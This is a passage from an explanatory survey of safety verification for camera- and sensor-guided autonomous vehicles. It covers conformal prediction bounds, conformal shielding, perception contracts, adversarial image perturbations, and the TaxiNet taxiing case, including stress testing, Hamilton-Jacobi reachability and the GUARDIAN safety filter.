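A single bound for a whole drive has to cover the largest error anywhere on the route, and the proof must then assume that error everywhere. Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, divide the possible states into regions and compute a bound for each from the largest error each drive had there. The permitted failure probabilities of the regions add up to 5 per cent, so all the bounds hold at once with at least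 95 per cent probability. A search program chooses the borders between regions, using separate data so that the choice doesn't bias the bounds. Verisig, the tool from the racing-car proofs, then computes the reachable states.

They tested this on two simulated vehicles with a 95 per cent guarantee. The first was Mountain Car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine must roll back and forth to climb a hill. In this version, a network estimates the car's position from blurred images. The second was the small racing car, which uses a network and a filter to estimate its place in the corridor from lidar readings. The comparison method sets a separate bound for each moment of the drive, regardless of the vehicle's state.

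| | Bounds by region | Bounds by time |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: total width of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 |
| Mountain Car: test drives within the error bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% |
| Mountain Car: computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours |
| Racing car: guaranteed distance from the walls | 20.95 cm | 19.99 cm |
| Racing car: test drives within the error bounds | 97.5% | 94.7% |
| Racing car: computing time | 213 hours | 198 hours |

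The Mountain Car columns compare the versions with the smallest reachable sets. The racing car columns compare the regional version that has the smallest reachable sets with the timed version that has the greatest guaranteed distance. The percentages are the share of drives in which errors stayed within the bounds. They don't measure how often the car was safe, because a car can exceed an error bound without hitting anything.

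Geng and colleagues describe the blurred images as a realistic shift in conditions. The blur did make the network's task harder, because the network had been trained on sharp images. But the calibration drives had the same blur as the test drives, so the premise of conformal prediction still held. The experiment shows that the method can produce a valid bound for a network working outside its training conditions. It doesn't test what happens when conditions change after calibration.

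### Conformal shielding

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) uses conformal prediction while the vehicle is moving. A shield is a safety filter for a vehicle that chooses from a short list of actions. The shield in this paper filters the actions of a simulated robot, which stands in for an aircraft taxiing by camera and can go left, right or straight. A neural network sorts each camera image into one of 15 states, each combining one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings.

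With conformal prediction, the network returns a set of states that should contain the true one with a probability that the researchers set to 95, 99 or 99.5 per cent. The shield permits an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set, much as Tan and colleagues' filter searched for a command that was safe for every plausible state. An action is acceptable if the chance of leaving the taxiway or turning too far within five steps is below a limit λ, assuming the best possible actions follow.

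This generally made failure less likely than with a shield that trusted the network's single best guess. But larger sets leave fewer permitted actions, and sometimes none, in which case the robot gets stuck. At 95 per cent this seldom happened, and the robot completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. At the two higher levels it completed its run less often because it got stuck so much, and the added safety came largely from the robot stopping.

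Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the probability of failure within n steps, but only for a robot with perfect perception that never gets stuck:

1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

Even with λ = 0.1, the strictest setting tested, this limit is 96 per cent after 30 steps. The actual probability can be much lower, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it is.

For imperfect perception, they leave the proof to future work. One obstacle is that the shield changes where the robot goes. They took the calibration images at random positions, but a shielded robot visits some positions far more often than others, so its images follow a different distribution. They suggest calibrating, driving with the shield, and calibrating again on the new images. They also compute failure probabilities from a model in which the network's error depends only on the robot's current state, but a patch of glare could cause the same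 error in several images in a row.

### When someone chooses the image

All these guarantees describe how often a module errs on images from a particular source, and an attacker replaces that source. The camera in the earlier example took 600 readings a minute and broke its error bound on 1 per cent of them, or about six. An attacker who can control enough of the image can choose one that breaks the bound every time, so that all 600 readings do.

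More samples don't solve this, because they only make the estimate of the error rate on ordinary inputs more precise. A module could pass on all 34,500 samples and still fail on a slightly altered version of every one. Random sampling almost never produces the exact pattern of small changes that makes an adversarial example.

The contract also doesn't limit the size of errors that breach it. The simulated aircraft landed safely despite about 14 breaches per landing, but an attacker can make every error large and push the aircraft the same way each time. Conformal prediction fails for the same reason. The attacker tries to put the attacked drive at the top of the ranking, so it is no longer equally likely to take any place.

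An inverse contract can fail even when the measurement is accurate. If someone put a copy of the marker on the floor, the quadcopter could measure the copy's position with very little error, compute a small ellipsoid around it and land there. With the conformal shield, an attacker could cause the network to leave the true state out of its set, and the shield would then permit actions that are safe in the states in the set but not in the true one. If the attacker made the set very large instead, the robot would stop.

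The experiments on these systems varied light, fog, blur and camera delay but included no attacker, so they did not test how easily someone could exploit these weaknesses in the assumptions. Li and colleagues warn that their guarantees make sense only if the images in use come from the same distribution as the samples, and they call for methods that detect when this stops being true.

### Bounds that allow for small changes

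If an attacker can change each image by at most ε, a designer can enlarge the conformal bound to cover the attack. Suppose that such a change can move the module's output by at most Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant like the one in Murray's certificates. If the error on the unaltered images is at most q, the error on the altered ones is at most

q + Lε

and this holds with the same probability as the original bound. With q = 0.4 metres and Lε = 0.2 metres, the proof must allow for an error of 0.6 metres.

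This assumes that the attack stays within the ε-ball, which excludes most stickers and projected images. The constant L must also hold for the module as it actually runs, and for a large network the best provable value may be so high that the bound is useless.

In closed loop, false readings also change the vehicle's path, so after a few seconds the camera may be somewhere no calibration drive reached. Even unaltered images from there would not resemble the calibration data, and q might be too small. A bound that holds in every state would avoid this problem, but calibration on ordinary drives doesn't provide one.

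### Wider contracts

A designer can also widen the contract to include every reading an attacker could cause. If the safety proof still succeeds, the attack is harmless however often it occurs. This works if the designer knows how far the attacker can shift the readings and the vehicle has enough safety margin.

A landing aircraft has little room for error. Li and colleagues obtained their proof by removing difficult lighting conditions until the contract was narrow enough, and an attacker with a strong light might be able to bring some of those conditions back. The quadcopter has a similar problem. An ellipsoid that included every position an attacker could suggest would never fit in the 10 cm box, so the quadcopter would keep measuring without landing.

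### Correcting a reading with the contract

Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a contract to replace doubtful readings. For a reading y, they consider the preimage of the contract, which is the set of all true states that could have produced y:

M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)}

The software picks the most dangerous state in this set and gives the controller the reading that a perfect sensor would produce there. For example, if a contract allows the measured gap to the car in front to be from 0.8 to 1.3 times the true gap, a reading of 40 metres could come from any true gap between 30.8 and 50 metres. The controller therefore acts as if the gap were 30.8 metres.

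Miao and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, with standard networks for detecting cars and lane markings. The car had to follow another vehicle without hitting it or leaving its lane. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect readings, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the networks. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, or 73 per cent, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect readings.

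The method's proof that the car stays safe assumes that the module always conforms to the contract. But the researchers used another neural network to learn the preimage from 5,000 examples, and on new data the learned set contained the true state only 91.2 per cent of the time. In all 12 scenarios where the correction failed, the true state was outside the learned set at some point. The researchers note that any method based on data would have this problem.

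The proof also assumes that states can be ranked by danger, so that any command that is safe in a more dangerous state is also safe in a less dangerous one. This is reasonable for braking, because a car that brakes hard enough for a gap of 30 metres is also safe at 50. The assumption fails for steering, because a car close to the left edge of its lane must steer right, but the same command could take a car near the right edge out of the lane, even if that car is slightly further from its edge and so in less danger.

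When both assumptions hold, an attacker who keeps the readings within the contract can make the car brake too early but can't make it crash. Pushing a reading outside the contract can remove the true state from the preimage, which happened without an attacker in those 12 scenarios.

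## An aircraft that taxis by camera: a proof, an attack and a defence on one system

TaxiNet is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a runway using a wing-mounted camera. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020), Boeing developed it for a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. University researchers built a much smaller version. Between 2020 and 2026, various groups searched these systems for failures, proved the small version safe under certain assumptions, attacked it and designed a defence with its own theorem.

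### From camera image to steering angle

The small version comes from *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing* (Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer, 2020). A light aircraft taxis at 5 m/s in X-Plane 11, a realistic flight simulator. The software crops each camera image, converts it to 128 × 256 grey pixels and divides it into 128 squares. For each square it keeps only the average of the 16 brightest pixels, which preserves the painted lines. It then shifts all the values to average 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes the system less sensitive to changes in overall brightness.

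From the resulting 8 × 16 image, a network with only 32 ReLUs estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its angle θ to the centreline, in degrees. In the version that researchers later verified, the steering angle in degrees is

φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

and the aircraft moves according to

```
p ← p + v Δt sin θ
θ ← θ + (v/L) Δt tan φ
```

where the speed v is 5 m/s and the distance L between the front and back wheels is 5 metres. (The second equation gives the change in θ in radians.) An aircraft that is parallel to the centreline but 5 metres to one side of it steers back at 3.7 degrees, and so turns by about 3.7 degrees per second.

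The edges of the runway are 10 metres from the centreline. If the estimates have constant errors of e_p metres and e_θ degrees, the aircraft settles at

p = −e_p − 0.59e_θ

A constant position error of 10 metres would therefore take the aircraft to the edge, as would a position error of 5 metres combined with a heading error of 8.4 degrees.

In 400 ordinary simulated runs, the aircraft was on average 0.29 metres from the centreline after 20 seconds, and never more than about a metre.

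### An image generator in place of the camera

Perception contracts leave the images out of the proof. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) included the images by replacing the camera with a neural network that generates a runway image for any p and θ. They trained it as part of a generative adversarial network, against a second network trained to distinguish its images from the simulator's. The 10,000 training images all came from one 200-metre stretch of runway.

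The generator has two other inputs, which account for differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as where the dashes of the centreline appear. It outputs an 8 × 16 image, the size that the controller's network takes as input. Joining the two networks gives a single network with four inputs in place of 128 pixels, which is small enough for a cell-by-cell analysis like Julian and Kochenderfer's for collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues divided the possible values of p and θ into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells and bounded the steering angle in each cell over all values of the two extra inputs. They marked every cell beyond the edge of the runway, then marked every cell from which the aircraft could enter a marked one, repeating this second step until it added no more cells.

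Katz and colleagues present the result as a map of starting states and do not give the percentage they proved safe. An aircraft that starts in an unmarked cell never leaves the runway. The safe region includes every position on the runway if the aircraft points roughly along it. In the undecided cells on the runway, the aircraft is near an edge and pointing outwards, and it probably couldn't turn back in time.

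They also proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway, with a heading angle of at most 10 degrees, reaches a small region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. It can still leave the runway before then. If it starts at the edge pointing 10 degrees outwards, it crosses the edge immediately, although the steering soon brings it back.

### The images that the proof covers

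The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. For a given p and θ, varying the two extra inputs produces images that form at most a two-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space. A small change to individual pixels almost always produces an image outside that surface. An attacker who alters pixels can therefore steer the aircraft off the runway without contradicting the proof. Katz and colleagues leave such noise to future work, along with other weather and times of day.

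They also narrowed the set of images during the work, because the generator often drew flawed ones near the limits of its two extra inputs. Each input originally ranged from −1 to 1, and they restricted it to between −0.8 and 0.8, which leaves 64 per cent of the possible combinations.

To check how well the generator represents the simulator, they computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. Changing one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1. The measure helps compare generators, but a small distance does not mean the proof holds for the real image. Changing all 128 pixels by 0.021 moves an image by only 0.24, and a change of that size, applied repeatedly, can take the aircraft off the runway.

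Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) state in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world. They calculate a tighter set of reachable states by tracking how the steering depends on the state and analysing several steps at once. The earlier method's final set is 175 per cent larger than theirs. The joined network is still used to test verification tools, for example in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

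### A more faithful generator

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, replace the generator with a world model, a network trained directly to reproduce the simulator's images. Its extra inputs can stand for physical quantities, which makes the guarantee easier to interpret. In their model of a braking car, the extra input is the sun's height, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof covers every height in that range.

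On the taxiing images, a world model with 231,000 parameters had a typical pixel error of 0.032, compared with 0.041 for a generator of about the same size by Katz and colleagues. The older generator was trained on the test images, so the real improvement may be larger. But 0.032 is still larger than the 0.021 change needed for the later attack. Random errors of that size do much less harm than deliberately chosen ones, but the comparison shows how closely a model would have to match the camera before its images could replace real ones under attack.

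Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with the new model. Their figures for how much computation a proof takes come from the braking car, which must stop before an obstacle. They divided the car's starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells.

| Images | Method | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, from the older generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
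| Grey, from the older generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, from the world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The computing times in the first two rows may not be comparable, because the hardware used for the first is unknown. In the last row, nearly all the undecided cells are ones the researchers had not yet analysed. They estimate that finishing the analysis would bring the total to about 3,600 GPU-hours, even with a simpler perception network than the original benchmark's.

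The second row uses the same generator as the first, so much of the progress came from the verification procedure. There is no formal guarantee that the world model accurately represents a real camera. The researchers also do not claim that their bounds account for every rounding error, and unaccounted rounding errors have produced false certificates for image networks.

### Searching for failures

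Julian and colleagues had looked for failures before anyone attempted a proof. They used adaptive stress testing, which searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a system fail. They assumed that small disturbances are more likely than large ones.

The aircraft took one image per second. For each image, a network verifier found the patterns that turned the aircraft furthest left and furthest right without changing any pixel by more than a fixed amount. This reduced the search to a choice between two patterns each second, instead of among all possible patterns of 128 pixels.

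| Largest change per pixel | Outcome |
|---|---|
| 0.020 | Stayed within 5 metres of the centreline |
| 0.027 | No failure found |
| 0.028 | Left the taxiway after 26 seconds |
| 0.035 | Left after 21 seconds |
| 0.040 | Left after 11 seconds |

With changes of up to 0.040, a constant push to the left was enough. At 0.035 it was not, but the search found a sequence that worked by turning the aircraft right and then sharply left. The aircraft crossed the centreline in a gap between two dashes, where the network was easier to mislead. When the researchers changed the starting position so that it crossed at a dash, the same sequence failed to push it off. When they replaced the verifier's patterns with the most effective of 5,000 random ones for each image, the aircraft stayed within 5 metres of the centreline, even with changes of up to 0.035.

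Fremont and colleagues tested Boeing's own TaxiNet with VerifAI, a toolkit that searches for failures by varying conditions in a simulator. They changed the weather, the time of day and the starting position, but not individual pixels. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline within 10 seconds and stay there for the rest of a 30-second run. It succeeded in only 55.2 per cent of more than 4,000 runs and left the runway in 9.1 per cent.

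Some causes were easy to find, such as dim light in the early morning and a crossing runway that hid the painted lines. The irregular results on clear afternoons were harder to explain, because the images were bright and sharp. The researchers suspected the aircraft's shadow, which moves across the picture after noon. When they turned off shadows in the simulator, the irregular results disappeared. When they gave the controller the true position and angle, all the failures they had found disappeared, so the network had caused them.

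Retraining on more varied images, with extra ones from the crossing and the start of the runway, raised the success rate to 86 per cent and cut departures from the runway to 0.5 per cent. The researchers say a 14 per cent failure rate is clearly too high for a safety-critical system, though this prototype was never meant for service. These failures happened without an attack, so an assumption that the network is accurate on unaltered images would already have been false.

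### A game against the worst disturbance

Both the design-time check and the defence described below use Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which treats safety as a game between two players. One player chooses the steering to keep the aircraft on the runway, while the other chooses disturbances, within fixed limits, to push it off.

Let c(x) be the current safety margin. For the aircraft this is 10 − |p|, its distance from the nearer edge. The value V(x) is the smallest margin that will occur during the run if both players make their best moves. A computer finds it by working backwards from the end of the run, where V = c, with the rule

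V now = min( c(x), max over u of min over d of V next )

Here u is the steering command, d is the disturbance, and "V next" is the value of the state they lead to. If V is zero or more, steering can keep the aircraft on the runway whatever the disturbances are.

For example, suppose the steering angle is limited to 12 degrees and the aircraft points 20 degrees outwards. If disturbances are small, the equations of motion imply that it will drift outwards by about another 1.6 metres before it is parallel to the runway. At 8 metres from the centreline, V is about 0.4 and the aircraft can still recover. At 9 metres, V is about −0.6 and the aircraft, though still on the runway, cannot avoid leaving it.

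A safety filter can use V much as it would use a control barrier function. It passes a command if V will still be zero or more after the worst disturbance, and otherwise replaces it with the command that gives the highest V. Using V spares the designer from inventing a barrier function, because a computer derives V from the equations of motion. However, the computer usually has to calculate V on a grid. With 101 points for each of three variables, the grid has about a million points, and a fourth variable would bring it to about 100 million.

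### Checking the steering rule in advance

*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses this game to check an aircraft's taxiing before it moves. The steering rule is fixed, so the first player has no choices to make. The second player chooses the errors in the estimated position and angle. The calculation for one set of error limits takes at most 2 seconds on a graphics processor.

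An aircraft that starts on the centreline stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within limits that include 99.68 per cent of those observed on simulated test images. With limits that include 99.7 per cent, the worst sequence of errors pushes the aircraft off the runway. Different steering coefficients kept it safe at 99.7 per cent, so the method can also help to improve the steering rule. If the rule reacts too strongly to the estimated position, the aircraft overcorrects. If it reacts too strongly to the estimated angle, the aircraft can drift off the runway while its estimates show it aligned with the centreline.

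The proof holds for any sequence of errors within the limits, including one that an attacker chooses. But even without an attacker, if the aircraft took one image per second and the errors were independent, they would exceed the limits at least once in about 6 per cent of 20-second runs. The test images contained no attacks, so they don't show how large the errors could become under attack.

Random simulation would be a poor substitute for the game. In a second case study, with a simulated rover, Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each starting state, but these missed many unsafe states that the game identified.

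### GUARDIAN: a range of states for each image

Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, calculate the limits during operation, from the image the aircraft has just received. Their safety filter assumes that an attacker has changed no pixel of the 8 × 16 image by more than ε. In each cycle it works as follows:

1. Consider every image within ε of the received one. The unaltered image must be among them.
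2. Use network verification to bound the network's estimates for all these images.
3. Widen the bounds by the largest error that the network makes on unaltered images. The resulting box must contain the true state.
4. Pass the normal steering command if V would stay at zero or more for every state in the box and every disturbance.
5. Otherwise, give the command with the best result in the worst case.

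Suppose the bounds on the estimated distance from the centreline are 7 and 9.5 metres, and the network's own error is at most 1 metre. The true distance is then between 6 and 10.5 metres. The box serves the same purpose as an inverse perception contract, but GUARDIAN computes most of it from the network instead of learning it from examples.

In the taxiing test, the attacker knew every parameter of the network and changed each pixel by at most 0.021, about 5 of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image. From the same starting position, the aircraft went past the 10-metre limit without the filter but stayed on the runway with GUARDIAN. Each cycle took 0.032 seconds on an ordinary desktop processor, within the 0.1 seconds available.

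The stress test had found no failure at 0.027, but it used one image per second and may have started the aircraft in a less vulnerable position. An unsuccessful search at one setting is therefore weak evidence about other settings.

### Steering hard when no command looks safe

Between 233 and 236 metres along the runway, the box extended past the edge. Some of the states in the box were already off the runway, so no command could be safe for all of them. The filter steered as far right as it could, and the aircraft stayed on the runway.

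By the theorem, this works if, for every state in the box that is in danger, steering further right is at least as good as steering less far right. The true state was safe before this cycle, so some command keeps it safe. Full right steering is at least as good as that command, whichever state in the box is the true one. The filter can therefore protect the aircraft without finding a command that is safe for every state in the box. The filter of Tan and colleagues, by contrast, needed a command that was safe for every plausible state, and no such command existed for the vehicle between two walls.

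To test the theorem, Rober and colleagues simulated 100,000 possible paths for the aircraft, with random starting states and disturbances, and all of them stayed on the runway. All the paths used the boxes from a single attacked run, so they show only where the aircraft could have been during that run. Whenever a simulated path left the box, the software moved it back inside, so some paths do not follow the equations of motion exactly.

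### Places where the sensors are weak

In a second experiment, a simulated vehicle used distance measurements to four landmarks instead of a camera, and a network estimated its position and speed from three successive sets of readings. The vehicle had to follow a roughly circular path inside a square 10 metres wide. The attacker could change each measured distance by up to 5 centimetres, and made the vehicle appear closer to the centre than it was so that the controller steered it outwards.

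The researchers compared two arrangements of landmarks, running each filter 20 times in each. The attack caused smaller errors when the landmarks formed a square than when most of them lay along one diagonal. Readings from landmarks along a line measure movement along that line well but movement across it poorly. GUARDIAN's boxes were larger where the readings carried less information, so its filter kept the vehicle further from the boundary there. GUARDIAN's filter kept the vehicle inside the boundary in every run, whereas an ordinary Hamilton-Jacobi filter, which treats the estimate as exact, did not. The network was smaller than in the taxiing test, and each cycle took about 0.004 seconds.

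A designer could use the same calculation before building anything, to find out where an additional landmark would help most.

### Comparison with barrier-function filters

Rober and colleagues also compared GUARDIAN with three filters based on barrier functions. The test system has one variable, which has to stay between −1 and 1. Its sensor is much less reliable near the lower limit, where an error of 0.1 shifts the estimate by about 0.4, compared with about 0.02 near the upper limit.

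The robust barrier function used one error bound everywhere, so it kept the system equally far from both limits. A version that adapts while running was less cautious but let the system cross the lower limit. The measurement-robust barrier function used the same bounds as GUARDIAN but restricted the system more. When the sensor error doubled to 0.2, GUARDIAN still kept the system within the original limits. The measurement-robust barrier function sometimes had no acceptable command, and the other two no longer guaranteed those limits.

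This example suits GUARDIAN particularly well because it has only one variable and one command, so moving towards the middle is always the right response near a limit. The guarantee fails only if the box is so wide that it reaches both limits at once. The researchers also acknowledge that the other filters were not designed for attacks. The comparison therefore shows an advantage on this kind of problem, but does not establish one for vehicles in general.

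### The premises of the theorem

GUARDIAN needs a bound on the network's error for unaltered images. Rober and colleagues write that a designer can determine and verify this bound after training. But as with perception contracts, test images can only give a bound that usually holds in similar conditions. Boeing's larger network failed when a shadow crossed the picture. If something similar happened here, the box might not contain the true state even without an attack.

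The theorem also covers only one command, here the steering angle. The vehicle with landmarks had two commands, but its sideways and forward motion were independent, so the researchers could build a separate filter for each. Separate filters are harder to build for a taxiing aircraft that both steers and brakes, because the effect of steering depends on speed.

The requirement for a common safe direction is not met if the box includes dangerous states near both edges of the runway, because the two edges require opposite commands. A designer can check part of this requirement in advance from the equations of motion, but the software has to check during operation whether the box is small enough, because that depends on the image. Rober and colleagues do not say what the aircraft should do if the check fails. Stopping would be the obvious response, but their model has a constant speed of 5 m/s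 and no brakes. Lin and colleagues' method avoids this difficulty because it gives its answer before the aircraft moves, but only for error limits that the designer has chosen.

The value of ε is the hardest premise to justify. All the results come from simulation, and the attack changes the 8 × 16 image after the software has shrunk it. An attacker with that much access to the aircraft's computer would have no obvious reason to keep the changes within 0.021. An attacker outside the aircraft would have to change the scene in front of the camera, and the shrinking method could make this easier. Each of the 128 values is the average of the 16 brightest pixels in its square, so a white spot of only 16 pixels, about 0.05 per cent of the cropped picture, can determine one value. On a mid-grey surface, the spot could raise that value by about 0.5, more than 20 times the ε in the taxiing test.
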